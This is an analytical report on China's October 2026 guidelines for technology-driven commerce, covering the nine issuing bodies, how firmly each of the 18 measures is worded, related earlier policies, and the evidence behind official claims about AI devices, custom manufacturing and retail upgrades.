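# China's 2026 guidelines on AI in retail, logistics and services

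## What China issued and why

On 19 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and eight other central bodies published the "Opinions on Accelerating Technology-Driven Commerce" (关于加快推进科技兴商的意见), which sets out 18 measures for spreading artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology through retail, logistics and consumer services. English-language reports mostly call the document "guidelines". The issuing bodies use "technology-driven commerce" (科技兴商) to mean the use of new technology throughout production, wholesale, logistics, retail, and services such as catering and elderly care. AI is the most prominent technology in the guidelines, but they also cover the Internet of Things (everyday objects that send data over a network), blockchain (a shared record that no single party can secretly alter) and digital twins (computer models that mirror a real shop, machine or site).

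The newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报) reprinted the full Chinese text the same morning under the title *商务部、中央网信办、国家发改委、教育部、科技部、工信部、文旅部、中国人民银行、市场监管总局，发布关于加快推进科技兴商的意见* (2026), crediting the Ministry's website. The reprint gives no document number or signing date and describes the text only as issued "recently" by the nine bodies, so 19 October is the date to cite. Some accounts date the guidelines to November, probably because they rely on late retellings such as Radio Santa Cruz's *China establece políticas al comercio impulsado por tecnologías*. The Cuban station published this Spanish version of People's Daily's *China issues first policy document dedicated to technology-driven commerce* (2026) on 1 November, but the People's Daily article had come out on 23 October.

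### The issuing bodies and the form of the document

"Opinions" (意见) are a standard type of Chinese policy document. Ministries use them to direct lower-level officials and to show companies and banks where policy is heading. They are not law, so a company that ignores one of the 18 measures commits no offence unless a separate law or regulation covers the same conduct.

The Ministry of Commerce handles China's domestic and foreign trade. *【以舊換新】全國商務工作會議：優化以舊換新政策，培育消費新增長*, a January report by the Hong Kong newswire reporter 黃, sets out the eight parts of the Ministry's 2026 work plan. Two concern the domestic market. One is to raise consumption, partly through the trade-in programme, which subsidises people who replace old cars, appliances and electronics. The other is to build a single national market with modern distribution. Most of the rest concerns exports, foreign investment and trade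 agreements. Because the Ministry does not run factories, universities or banks, measures that involve all three need other bodies to sign. The guidelines make the Ministry the coordinator but assign no measure to any other signatory by name, so local officials have to infer who is responsible from each body's usual work.

| Issuing body | What it oversees | Nearest subject in the guidelines (no official assignment) |
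|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Commerce | Domestic and foreign trade | Coordination; retail, wholesale and e-commerce |
| Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Online services, content and data | Limits on the use of commercial data |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Fit with the national five-year plan |
| Ministry of Education | Schools, universities and vocational colleges | Training programmes with companies |
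| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Turning laboratory results into products |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Manufacturing, electronics and telecoms | Smart devices, robots and flexible factories |
| Ministry of Culture and Tourism | Museums, performance and travel | AI pilots in culture and tourism |
| People's Bank of China | Central banking | Lending for new equipment and consumer venues |
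| State Administration for Market Regulation | Product quality, competition and standards | Certification checks on goods sold online |

Several ministries responsible for areas covered by the guidelines did not sign them. The Ministry of Finance did not sign, although one measure concerns public money. Neither did the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees care for the elderly, the National Health Commission, or the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, which recognises new occupations. Care homes and clinics that want to act on the guidelines will still have to deal with authorities that had no formal part in issuing them.

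### The press conference

The State Council Information Office, the press office of China's cabinet, held a press conference on the guidelines the same day. The main speaker was Yuan Xiaoming, an assistant minister of commerce. According to 杨 (2026) in the Science and Technology Daily report *九部门联合发文加快推进科技兴商*, Yuan divided the measures into four fields of application (better consumer goods, more services, smoother distribution, and new kinds of commercial setting) and six kinds of support (standards, infrastructure, safety regulation, research, training and finance). The guidelines list three measures for each field, then one for each kind of support.

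Yuan called the policy new, comprehensive and practical, and IT之家's *商务部：今年 1-9 月，重点平台智能眼镜销售额增长 1.1 倍*, a report by a Chinese technology site, gives the explanation at length. "New" meant putting technology first and following changes in what people buy. "Comprehensive" meant covering the whole chain from product research to the final sale, as well as both old trades, such as catering and housekeeping, and new ones. "Practical" meant that the policy starts from known problems and that people can put it into effect and check the results. For example, the guidelines promote flexible manufacturing, in which a factory can switch quickly between small batches, to address goods that do not match demand. They also provide for checks of product certificates on e-commerce platforms to address poor quality online. But the text contains no numerical target or deadline, which is hard to reconcile with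 the promise that results can be checked.

Yuan said the financial measures would ease the funding problems of businesses, including small ones, according to 黃 in *《駐京專電》商務部等九部門出台18條舉措加快推進科技興商*. Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the ministry would work with the Ministry of Commerce to spread the use of AI computers and phones, partly through the trade-in programme, and would bring manufacturers and sellers together so that smart products go on sale.

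### AI agents and embodied AI

Two terms in the guidelines need explaining, because much of what is unfamiliar in them depends on these.

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through several steps. It usually relies on a large language model, an AI system that responds to text with text. The model chooses a first step, uses other software to carry it out (such as a stock database, booking system or payment service), and chooses the next step based on the result. A shop's chatbot can tell a customer that a jacket is sold out, while an agent with the right access could look for the jacket in other branches, reserve one and book a courier. The guidelines use the term 商业智能体, commercial agent, which the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *陸9部門推「科技興商」政策 加速AI、機器人應用擴大內需* renders in English as "AI Agent". They list agents for shopping advice, for running a business and for logistics. They do not define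 the term or distinguish agents from ordinary shop software, which matters to anyone who has to count agents or apply the stricter rules that the guidelines foresee for riskier ones.

Embodied AI (具身智能) is AI that acts through a physical machine. Cameras and other sensors detect the surroundings, a model selects a movement, motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats. Examples include a warehouse robot that picks items from a shelf and a humanoid robot that folds laundry. The guidelines name household service and commercial logistics as areas for its use. China already makes many such machines. Wei said that more than 400 models of humanoid robot were on offer in the first half of 2026, that output had passed 40,000 units, and that the ministry expected more than 100,000 for the year. These figures measure production and don't show how many of the robots do useful work in shops or warehouses.

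### The economic setting

China issued the guidelines on the same day it released its economic figures for the first three quarters. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported that retail sales of consumer goods, which include catering, rose 1.1% from a year earlier to 37 trillion yuan (about 5.5 trillion US dollars). Sales of goods alone rose 1%, while retail sales of services, a separate series, rose 5%.

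Growth of 1.1% comes to roughly 400 billion yuan over nine months, which is very little for a government that had made domestic demand a top priority. Commerce minister Wang Wentao said in March that both the Communist Party's annual economic conference and the government's work report had put expanding it first for 2026, according to 海 in *商務部：三方面入手全力促消費、擴內需*. Wang also said that retail sales of services had grown by an average of 10.4% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth of 5% looks like a sharp slowdown by comparison, although the earlier average includes the rebound of 2023, after China lifted its pandemic restrictions. Services were still the stronger side of consumption, and the guidelines treat them as a separate field. Meng Yue, who heads the Ministry's department for market development, said the emphasis reflects a shift in people's concerns from whether a service is available to whether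 it is any good.

In July the Ministry had listed three problems facing retailers, namely a mismatch between supply and demand, rising operating costs, and an imbalance between online and offline trade (Zou, 2026, *China unveils plan to modernize retail sector by 2030*). The official case for technology-driven commerce is largely that it would address the first two.

### The official case

Yuan argued that as living standards rise, people care more about product quality and the shopping experience, and that new technology can improve both. As evidence, Yuan cited smart glasses, whose sales on major platforms rose 110% in the first nine months of 2026. That growth shows that a new device can find buyers quickly, but the figure doesn't include total sales or show whether buyers spent more overall or just bought less of something else.

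People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, made the economic argument more fully and in its own voice. It argued that technology lets businesses offer more goods and services, and more kinds of occasions to buy them. Technology also makes it easier to decide what to buy, and it cuts logistics costs by making distribution more efficient. Together, these effects should bring supply and demand into balance at a higher level.

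Each step has a plausible mechanism. The guidelines promote consumer-to-manufacturer production (C2M), in which a factory uses orders or data that come directly from customers to decide what to make. It can then serve small groups of buyers without piling up unsold goods. Shoppers spend time comparing forty similar rice cookers and may still doubt their choice, so a good adviser, human or software, might turn some abandoned searches into purchases. Cheaper logistics can lower prices or make it worthwhile to deliver to a village that couriers used to skip. These mechanisms address people who hold back because shops offer the wrong things or make buying too much trouble. They will do less to raise spending among people who lack money or fear for their jobs.

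Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, argues in Global Times' *China rolls out tech-driven commerce plan to push AI-powered manufacturing* that consumption also supports technology. Developing a new technology costs a great deal before the first sale. A larger market spreads that cost over more units, so the product can break even and pay for further development. On this view, China's shoppers are valuable to its AI and robot makers as early customers, whether or not total consumption rises. An earlier policy text on AI and consumption, which the newsletter Sinocism (2026) published in translation, makes the same link. Its general section lists China's very large market and plentiful consumer data as advantages, and names new AI industries among the aims. This second purpose helps explain why a document about commerce has a passage on bringing brain-computer interfaces to market. The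 guidelines could achieve it without raising consumption, if robot makers found buyers while households spent no more than before.

### Earlier and later policies

The guidelines follow a series of related policies. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, a general instruction to use AI across the economy. Late that year the government added a special initiative for AI in manufacturing, which the first of the guidelines' 18 measures extends. Wei said that more than 30% of large industrial firms now use AI. Next came the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, which the nine bodies say the guidelines carry out.

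In April 2026 the Ministry and five other bodies issued 16 measures on e-commerce, meant to tie online trade more closely to the rest of the economy, according to *大公報：借力電商發展 強化貿易中心地位* from the Hong Kong agency 中評社. The official English summary on gov.cn also mentions clearer responsibilities for platforms.

The "AI plus consumption" opinions, which Sinocism translated, are dated 9 June and were published on 18 June. They contain 17 measures from the Ministry and seven other bodies, according to Italpress' *Cina* (2026), and cover smart products, AI in services and new places to try both. They also encourage local governments to subsidise smart devices within the trade-in programme, as *КМГ* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа noted.

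In July China issued a five-year plan for consumption, and nine bodies again issued opinions on innovation in retail. The retail opinions aim to build a modern retail system by 2030 and promote smart shopping guides, drone delivery and unstaffed shops, according to 黃, in *《駐京專電》商務部等9部門：支持大型零售經營主體以合作等方式「走出去」*. They also deal with unfair competition and false advertising. In August the Ministry published opinions on consumption in China's counties. Sinocism (2026) lists these under the document number 商流通函〔2026〕371号, which is not the number of the October guidelines. Guidelines on consumption infrastructure followed in November.

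Yuan called the October guidelines the first document to take technology-driven commerce as its theme, and that description of the theme is accurate. The June opinions cover AI and consumers, and the July opinions cover retailers. The October guidelines cover factories, wholesalers, warehouses, shops and service providers together, and they include technologies other than AI. However, many of the individual ideas appeared earlier. The June opinions included companion robots, and the July opinions included smart shopping guides. A city that opens a shop with an AI sales adviser in 2027 could therefore credit it to the retail opinions, the guidelines or both. An official who has to report on the guidelines alone will need to know which projects were under way before 19 October.

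## What the 18 measures ask for and how binding they are

The nine bodies signed the guidelines on 13 October 2026, six days before publication, according to Xinhua's reprint of the full text, *商务部等9部门关于加快推进科技兴商的意见* (2026). Each of the 18 measures is a single paragraph containing several instructions, often of different strength. A measure may begin with an order to continue an existing programme and end with a suggestion to companies, so officials need to read it clause by clause.

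The table grades the wording on four levels:

- **Firm:** officials are to carry out a named programme or a specific task.
- **Medium:** officials are to promote, develop or cultivate something, with no set task.
- **Soft:** officials encourage, support or guide others, who make the decision.
- **Tentative:** the wording goes no further than exploring an idea, or applies only to places with the right conditions.

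These grades interpret the verbs and are not an official scale. The column on who would have to act is also an inference.

| No. | What the measure asks for | Who would have to act | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue the "AI + manufacturing" programme; offer more smart phones, computers, home devices, wearables and robots; renew old brands and farm products | Industry ministry, manufacturers, farm producers | Firm on the programme; soft on devices with open-source operating systems |
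| 2 | Flexible factories, C2M and AI-based customisation | Manufacturers, local industry officials | Medium; soft on AI models in factories |
| 3 | Show new technology at trade fairs; bring smart products and services to counties | Fair organisers, local commerce offices, sellers | Medium |
| 4 | Smart housekeeping platforms, digital catering, AI in health services, smart care for the elderly and small children | Service firms; commerce, health and civil affairs authorities | Firm on publishing catering cases; tentative on AI in health and on smart care homes |
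| 5 | Upgrade the national education platform; run AI pilots in culture and tourism; offer new ways to watch sport; spread simpler televisions | Education and culture ministries; sport and broadcasting authorities | Firm on the platform and pilots; medium on the rest |
| 6 | Companion robots and virtual humans, ultra-high-definition video, AI-assisted design for cultural brands | Technology, culture and entertainment companies | Medium; soft on video |
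| 7 | Carry out the digital supply chain plan; spread automated warehouses, unmanned delivery and green packaging | Commerce and transport authorities, logistics firms | Firm on the plan; medium on equipment |
| 8 | Digitise wholesale and farm-produce markets; carry out the retail upgrade project; improve stock control and delivery | Local commerce offices, wholesalers, retailers | Firm on the project; soft on companies' own tools |
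| 9 | Raise quality in e-commerce through authentication, certificate checks and traceable QR codes | Market regulators, platforms, sellers | Firm on certificate checks; medium on authentication |
| 10 | Commercial agents, embodied AI in homes and logistics, virtual shopping | Technology firms, retailers, logistics firms | Medium; soft on digital twins |
| 11 | Carbon footprints, plant-based materials, green malls and restaurants, second-hand trade and recycling | Retailers, restaurants, logistics parks, recyclers | Medium; soft on carbon records |
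| 12 | Venues that mix shopping with culture, tourism, sport and health | Pilot cities, venue operators | Medium; soft on local choice of sites |
| 13 | Apply national standards that grade AI devices; upgrade commerce standards; run standards pilots | Market regulator, industry and commerce ministries | Firm; tentative on new uses of standards |
| 14 | Cloud computing for commerce, computing power for AI start-ups, shared data sets and trusted data spaces | Industry ministry, data authorities, cloud providers | Firm on the start-up programme; medium on the rest |
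| 15 | Graded governance of commercial agents, limits on data use, sandboxes | Cyberspace, commerce and market regulators | Firm on setting data limits, but cautious on agents; tentative on a list of barred data uses |
| 16 | Research on displays and devices; technology centres; bring brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI to market | Science, industry and commerce ministries; laboratories | Medium |
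| 17 | Joint training by colleges and companies; new occupations such as work with logistics robots | Education and human resources authorities, colleges, large firms | Soft on training; medium on occupations |
| 18 | Use existing public funds; lend for new venues and equipment | Finance authorities, central bank, banks | Medium on public funds; soft on lending |

### Reading the verbs

The strongest common verb is 实施, "implement". It occurs in five measures (1, 7, 8, 13 and 14), each time with a named programme, project or set of standards. Under measure 7, for example, officials are to implement a special action on digital supply chains, in which suppliers, warehouses and shops share data on orders and stock. Eight central bodies had already issued the plan for this action in 2025, according to *商务部流通发展司负责人解读《加快数智供应链发展专项行动计划》* (2025), an official explanation reposted by Guangde's commerce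 bureau. A city official can therefore look up the tasks in that plan, which the guidelines mainly endorse again rather than expand.

"Promote" usually translates either 推动 (push along) or 推广 (spread). Measure 9 promotes authentication before shipping, which means checking that an item such as a handbag is genuine before sending it to the buyer. Officials could promote it by publicising the practice or introducing platforms to inspection firms, but no platform has to adopt it. The same measure is firmer about China Compulsory Certification, the safety mark that certain products need before anyone may sell them. Officials are to strengthen online checks of these certificates, and a separate legal duty already binds sellers.

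"Encourage" (鼓励) occurs six times and leaves the decision to whoever is being encouraged. In measure 8, the nine bodies encourage companies to use digital technology for shop layout, stock, delivery, tracing goods and after-sales service. A supermarket that keeps its stock records on paper breaks no rule, and its local commerce office can still meet the measure by offering advice or a demonstration.

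Measure 4 is even weaker. It supports places with the right conditions in exploring AI for health management, pharmacy services and rehabilitation. The text doesn't define those conditions, so a county with few doctors and little money can reasonably decide that it doesn't meet them. A city that wants to run a trial gets political cover but no exemption from medical rules.

Where a measure says "explore" (探索), an attempt is enough, even if it produces no result. Measure 15 uses the word for a "negative list" of ways companies may not use data. A ministry could study such a list, decide not to publish it and still have explored the idea.

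The guidelines contain none of the usual Chinese terms for "must not" or "prohibit". The most direct demand on officials is in the closing paragraph, where the nine bodies tell local governments and departments to recognise the importance of technology to commerce and to strengthen leadership and coordination. This puts some pressure on officials, because their superiors may ask what they have done, but the paragraph sets no standard for judging whether they have complied.

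### Targets, money and responsibility

The guidelines set no deadlines and often use 一批 ("a batch of") where a numerical target might go. The phrase occurs seven times: once each for custom brands, catering cases, leading supply chain companies, data sets and technology transfer bodies, and twice for new consumer venues. A batch could mean three venues or three hundred, so anyone judging delivery will need to settle on a number beforehand to avoid accepting almost any result.

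The guidelines provide no new budget. Measure 18 calls for the coordinated use of existing funding channels, so a shop or city must seek money from programmes governed by other documents.

A document of this type can assign tasks to specific bodies. In 2023, the Ministry of Commerce and eight other bodies issued *关于支持新能源汽车贸易合作健康发展的意见*, their opinions on trade in electric and other new-energy vehicles, and named the bodies responsible after individual measures. The measure on research abroad, for instance, went to the industry ministry, the commerce ministry and local governments. The opinions were also addressed to provincial governments and stated that the State Council had agreed. The October text, as Xinhua reprinted it, has no addressee, does not mention State Council consent and does not assign measures to specific bodies.

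The July opinions on retail are firmer in several ways. They aim for a modern retail system by 2030, and Xinhua's *China to accelerate innovative development of retail industry* (2026) reports a further aim of cultivating a number of globally competitive retailers by then. Neither aim includes a figure, so an evaluator would know when to check progress but not what level to expect.

The July opinions also offer more practical help, with sections on land, finance, taxes and faster approvals, according to China.com.cn's *商务部等部门联合印发《关于加快零售业创新发展的意见》* (2026). They also contain prohibitions, which are blunter than anything in the October text. Platforms may not force merchants to pay for subsidies or join promotions, as 聯合新聞網 reported. A regulator would still need a statute to fine a platform, but platforms can tell from the wording which conduct regulators intend to pursue.

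Some of the ministries missing from the October signatories signed other related documents. The transport ministry, which covers the unmanned delivery in measure 7, signed the 2025 supply chain plan, and the finance and human resources ministries signed the July retail opinions. The health and civil affairs authorities signed neither document, and some of the most tentative wording in the guidelines concerns their subjects. AI in clinics and care homes is therefore likely to depend more than other areas on decisions made outside the guidelines.

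### How officials carry out such a document

Under the closing paragraph, the Ministry of Commerce, as coordinator, is to explain the policy and to collect and spread successful examples. The paragraph includes no schedule for progress reports and no request for examples of failure. Successful examples can help a city copy a good idea, but the city can't learn from them how often the idea fails.

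Opinions are put into practice in shops and warehouses in several ways. One is through a provincial or city plan that turns general wording into tasks. In July, Chongqing's government (2026) did this for a 2025 national policy on cities that attract international shoppers, in *重庆市加力培育建设国际消费中心城市若干政策措施*. The plan puts the municipal commerce commission in charge of upgrading major shopping districts, lists the finance and tax offices among those that must help, and offers eligible projects up to 20 million yuan. The October guidelines contain none of these three elements.

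The ministries also use pilots, in which they choose some cities, let them try a policy and extend it if they like the results. Officials also draw up lists of model cities, companies or cases. For example, the Ministry of Commerce's call for model supply chain cities and companies (商务部, 2023) let each province nominate up to three cities and ten companies. Applicants had to submit a form, a written case and a set of indicators, which the provincial commerce department checked before passing on its choices. A place on such a list shows that an applicant met the selectors' criteria, but not how ordinary companies are doing, since the provinces put forward their best.

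Standards work more slowly but can apply more widely. China's national standards are either compulsory or recommended, and a company can ignore a recommended one until a law, a contract or a buyer's rules require it. Measure 13 will therefore matter more if, for example, cities start to ask for graded AI devices when they pay subsidies.

The guidelines give no one a right to payment. Funding is decided separately, often under its own rules. For instance, Shenzhen's government gazette, *深圳市人民政府公报* (2026), lists revised rules for the fund for the city's pilot in modern commerce and distribution. A retailer in Shenzhen that wants a grant would need to read rules of this kind.

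### From plan to projects: the retail upgrade

Under Measure 8, officials are to implement the retail innovation and upgrade project, which was already under way before the 2026 guidelines. A policy list kept by 文化和旅游部, the culture and tourism ministry, dates the project's plan to 16 December 2024 and attributes it to the offices of seven departments. In 2025 the ministries chose 38 cities for the first round of pilots. By 9 July 2026 those cities had finished 625 renovation projects covering 24.1 million square metres and attracted 75.6 billion yuan of investment in them, according to Xie Xiyao (2026) in Xinhua's *多部门力促零售业创新发展 让百姓放心消费*. That is an average of about 16 projects per city and 121 million yuan per project.

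The Ministry and four other departments had already invited more cities to apply for a second round in April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The second batch of national retail industry innovation and promotion pilot cities* (2026). Applicants had to be cities of at least prefecture level, the tier below the province, with a good starting position, practical policies and a work plan for the pilot.

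It took about 19 months to get from a national plan to several hundred finished projects, which suggests that the Ministry can turn a general policy into building work when it selects cities and follows up. The evidence of benefit is weaker, because the figures do not show how much of the investment owners would have made anyway, or whether the renovated malls took customers from their neighbours. Xie also reports that Jilin province, where the city of Changchun is a pilot, ranked fourth in the country for growth in retail sales in the first quarter of 2026, but many things besides one city's renovations could have affected that ranking.

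A mall that reopens in 2027 in one of the 38 cities counts as part of this older project, unless its managers can identify something they did because of the October text.

### Green commerce and mixed venues

Measure 11 covers green commerce and includes a proposal to use blockchain to calculate product carbon footprints. A carbon footprint is the total greenhouse gas released over a product's life, from raw materials to disposal. To calculate it, a company collects data from its suppliers, factories and hauliers, converts each use of fuel, power or material into emissions, and adds them up. A blockchain protects those records from later changes, but it doesn't prevent a supplier from entering the wrong amount of coal, so the company still needs meters and inspections.

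The rest of the measure promotes advanced biofuels, materials made from plants and other biological sources, biodegradable plastics, and smarter systems for second-hand goods and recycling, and calls for green malls, restaurants and logistics parks to serve as models. Some of this work was already in progress. One of the nine technology centres that the Ministry had set up before the guidelines tested a logistics system for new-energy vehicles on several trunk roads in northern China. The system cut energy use by 30% and carbon emissions by 15%, according to Beijing News' *《关于加快推进科技兴商的意见》以18条具体举措推动商贸全链条智能化、绿色化、融合化发展* (2026). Emissions could fall by less than energy use if, for example, lorries switched from diesel to electricity that came largely from coal. But Beijing News gives neither the baseline nor the number of vehicles, so hauliers can't yet tell what savings to expect from their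 own fleets.

Measure 12 covers places that combine shopping with culture, tourism, sport and health. It promotes virtual reality and digital twins. For example, a museum with a shop and restaurants next door might let visitors use a headset to walk through a lost palace. The measure directs local governments to focus on pedestrian streets, shopping districts and tourist sites.

Unlike most of the other measures, measure 12 has identifiable funding, because it builds on an existing pilot of new kinds of consumption in 50 cities. Xie reported that by July the cities had put forward more than 6,000 projects and the central authorities were paying out a first 8.6 billion yuan, an average of 172 million yuan per city. The Ministry hoped the projects would attract more than 300 billion yuan of investment, but this was a forecast based on applications. Officials in cities outside the pilot who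 want to act on measure 12 would have to find another source of funds.

### Follow-up since October

At the October press conference, ministries promised some more detailed documents. The industry ministry said it would publish a 2026 guide to standards for humanoid robots and draft the standards users need most urgently, according to Wang Wenbo's (2026) Economic Information Daily report *我国首份“科技兴商”系统性文件出炉*. The culture ministry said it would explore how to establish who owns digital cultural assets, such as scans of museum pieces, and how to price and trade them. The robot guide is the easier promise to check because it has a title and a year.

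Economic Daily's *科技兴商激活市场潜能* (2026) reported on 9 November that the culture ministry had also selected 14 projects for the AI pilot in culture and tourism mentioned in measure 5. In the same article, Guo Weihua, of the research institute of the China International Electronic Commerce Center, argued that implementation depends on local governments issuing detailed rules quickly. Guo suggested starting with steps that bring fast results and using sandboxes where the risks are unclear.

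No provincial or city plan issued under the guidelines has appeared in news coverage, though one may exist. The local plans that appeared in November are based on other policies. For example, Henan's commerce department and 18 other provincial bodies issued a plan for car services and sales on 9 November, with a target of more than 330,000 charging connectors by the end of 2028, according to IT之家's *河南：2028 年底前累计建成充电枪超 33 万个，支持各市县取消皮卡车进城限制*.

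Wenzhou, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang province, comes closer to the subject of the guidelines. In its plan for 2026 to 2028, the city promises at least 100 new real-world settings a year where companies can try out technology, according to Zhou Dazheng (2026) in the Wenzhou Daily report *把整座城市变成新技术“试验场”！*. The plan covers 28 fields, including embodied AI, smart logistics, elderly care and new forms of consumption. The city will compensate first buyers of new products for some of the risk and excuse officials for honest mistakes if they did their duty. These provisions address the problem that a manager who buys an untested robot takes the blame if it fails. But city officials traced the plan to national policies on test settings and advanced industry, not to technology-driven commerce.

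## Making and selling smart goods

Measures 1, 2, 3, 9 and 13 cover goods from design to home delivery. Measure 1 continues the "AI plus manufacturing" programme, through which ministries encourage factories to use AI in research, design, production and marketing.

### AI in design and production

Among other methods, the industry ministry posts technical problems and lets companies compete to solve them. Wei Wei of the ministry said it would keep doing so to get AI tools that are good value and easy to copy, according to *9部门首提“科技兴商” ，18条举措重塑商贸全链条* (祝, 2026).

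One example is a draft call on Dongguan's government website, *国家人工智能应用中试基地（消费领域移动终端方向）揭榜挂帅任务申报指南*, for AI that designs circuit boards for phones and similar devices. Engineers now place the components and route the wiring largely by hand, and a late change can mean redoing much of the work. By the end of 2026, the AI should lay out the key areas itself and shorten the main design stages by an average of 20%. At least 80% of its layouts should meet the electrical requirements. Up to one in five could still fail, so engineers would have to check them all.

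On production lines, cameras photograph each part and a model checks the images for flaws. Such systems find defects on the scale of a thousandth of a millimetre and work more than five times as efficiently as human inspectors, according to 人民日报's *抢抓人工智能、新能源发展机遇 工业对经济增长贡献率超35%* (2026). A factory manager would also want to know how many flaws the system misses and how many good parts it rejects.

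The ministry's figure of more than 30% for AI use covers firms "above designated size" (规模以上). The threshold is annual revenue of 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars), according to *चीन में एआई तकनीक का तेज विकास* by the Indian news agency IANS, so some of these firms are fairly small. Officials have also applied the figure to two different groups. Wang Weiming, the ministry's chief engineer, gave it for manufacturers, while Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of its science and technology department, gave it for all industrial firms, according to *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%* (和, 2026). Neither official's reported remarks include a minimum level of use, so a firm with one AI camera may count the same as a factory that uses AI throughout.

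The appliance maker Midea uses AI more heavily. Its staff built more than 20,000 AI agents in the first half of 2026, which saved over 9 million hours of work and 450 million yuan, according to *빼빼로데이 때 중국에선 AI 글래스, AI 토이 불티나는 이유*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews. Fourteen core agents raised efficiency in the main tasks by more than 30% on average. The savings work out at 50 yuan an hour, which looks like a labour cost. Midea may have calculated the money saved by putting a price on the hours, and if so, its actual spending may have fallen by less.

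### Production to order

Measure 2 promotes C2M and the flexible factories that it depends on. In the purest form, a customer orders a jacket to measure and the factory then makes it. More often the factory works from early signs of demand:

1. An online platform collects orders and searches and passes a summary to the maker. Searches for short green padded jackets, say, have doubled.
2. A model uses these data to forecast sales over the next few weeks.
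3. The factory makes a small batch, well below the forecast.
4. The jackets go on sale, and the maker watches how fast each size and colour sells and how many buyers send back.
5. The maker reorders what sells and drops the rest, and the new sales data go into the next forecast.

The maker saves money by waiting until it knows more about demand before deciding how many goods to make. In a hypothetical example, a maker expects to sell 10,000 jackets, but shoppers want only 7,400. Each jacket costs 100 yuan to make. Preparing the production line takes four hours and costs 5,000 yuan per batch, whatever the batch size. The example assumes that each new batch arrives before the last one sells out.

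| | One batch of 10,000 | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches needed | 1 | 8 | 37 |
| Jackets unsold | 2,600 | 600 | 0 |
| Cost of unsold jackets | 260,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan | 0 |
| Set-up time | 4 hours | 32 hours | 148 hours |
| Set-up cost | 5,000 yuan | 40,000 yuan | 185,000 yuan |
| Unsold stock plus set-up | 265,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | 185,000 yuan |

Batches of 1,000 save 165,000 yuan compared with the single large batch, even though they need 28 more hours of set-up. Batches of 200 leave nothing unsold but cost more overall than batches of 1,000 because they need so much more set-up time. If the original forecast had been right, ten batches of 1,000 would have added 45,000 yuan in set-up costs without reducing unsold stock. C2M therefore makes the most sense where demand is hard to predict and a factory can change over cheaply.

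Measure 2 encourages factories to use large AI models for industry and "edge intelligence", meaning AI that runs on computers beside the machines and can adjust them without waiting for a distant data centre. These tools might shorten the changeover, but they can't do much about a supplier who needs three weeks to dye the cloth. That supplier may also end up holding the spare stock that the jacket maker would otherwise hold. Search data can also be misleading, because a platform that puts green jackets on its front page will record more interest in them.

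Guo Weihua, the e-commerce researcher, argued in Economic Daily that C2M helps supply catch up with what consumers now expect. Guo's evidence included a 31.1% rise in larger retailers' sales of communications equipment in September 2026. But many new phones came out that month, and phone makers usually build up stock before a launch, so the rise is weak evidence for that claim.

Sales from specialist manufacturing districts are more relevant evidence. IT之家 (2026) reported Ministry of Commerce data showing that, from January to October, online sales rose 33.6% for wigs from Xuchang in Henan province and 16.8% for clay teapots from Yixing in Jiangsu. The Ministry credits a policy of linking e-commerce to such districts. A workshop that sells online can see its orders at once, which is the first step of C2M, but the growth figures don't show whether the workshops made goods to order or ended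 up with less unsold stock. To judge measure 2, an official would need figures for unsold stock from before and after workshops began making goods to order, along with set-up costs.

### What the sales figures measure

The 110% rise in smart glasses from January to September refers to sales value on the platforms that the Ministry of Commerce monitors. OhmyNews reports that sales in the first half of the year reached 909,000 pairs, up 85.5%, and 1.88 billion yuan, up 98.7%. The average price was about 2,070 yuan, some 7% higher than a year earlier, so most of the growth in value came from selling more pairs.

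Buyers returned between 30% and 70% of smart glasses. If the sales figures include those returns, people kept between 270,000 and 640,000 pairs. OhmyNews gives three reasons for the returns: the glasses weigh 35 to 50 grams, about twice as much as an ordinary pair; the battery lasts two to four hours with the AI switched on; and the functions fall short of what buyers expected. Sales after returns would therefore be better evidence for the guidelines than total sales.

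Wei's figure of more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026 counts shipments, which usually means goods leaving the maker for a distributor or shop. The definition of a smart device must be narrow, because China produced 298 million smartphones in the first quarter alone, according to the news agency 中評社 in *人工智能終端 迎來“體檢表”*. The count may include only devices with certain AI functions, or only those for the Chinese market. Without the definition, nobody can be sure that a count next year would measure the same thing.

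More recent figures also point to strong demand for some devices. Online sales rose 42.5% for wearables and 32.4% for laptops in October, IT之家 reported, although online sales of all goods rose only 2.9% over the first ten months.

Measure 3 aims to widen the market for smart goods, including in China's counties. AI toys, which hold simple conversations with children, already sell for around 99 yuan in small towns and villages, according to OhmyNews. Buyers return about half of them. After-sales service may matter as much as supply. Repairs and warranties accounted for 31% of complaints about household appliances on the Black Cat platform in late October, compared with 13% for false advertising, according to 經濟通's *黑貓大數據：雙十一期間日用電器投訴量增17%，雪櫃佔最多*, an AI-generated summary of the platform's data. A county carrying out measure 3 could start by checking who repairs the devices already there.

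### The dispute over "AI" appliances

The growth figures for AI goods also depend on what sellers choose to call AI, and in autumn 2026 shoppers and manufacturers argued about this in public. 快科技's *董明珠怒怼有人说AI家电是噱头* (2026) collected the complaints during the Singles' Day sales, China's largest online shopping event. Some fridges open on a spoken command, but pulling the door open by hand is faster. Some washing machines supposedly recognise fabrics, but their simple sensors can't tell wool from cashmere, so the owner still has to choose the programme. Shoppers also complained that makers charge far more for a model with an AI label even when the main hardware is the same. A fridge may last ten years, while its AI may become outdated in one or two, or stop working properly when the maker ends updates.

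Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree, replied in a live broadcast that many brands pass off internet connection and voice control as advanced AI. Dong said AI was a way for small firms without their own technology to fleece customers, but brought real improvements for strong firms. Large firms such as Gree would gain if shoppers accepted this distinction. But the complaints are about particular functions, and large companies can sell pointless functions too.

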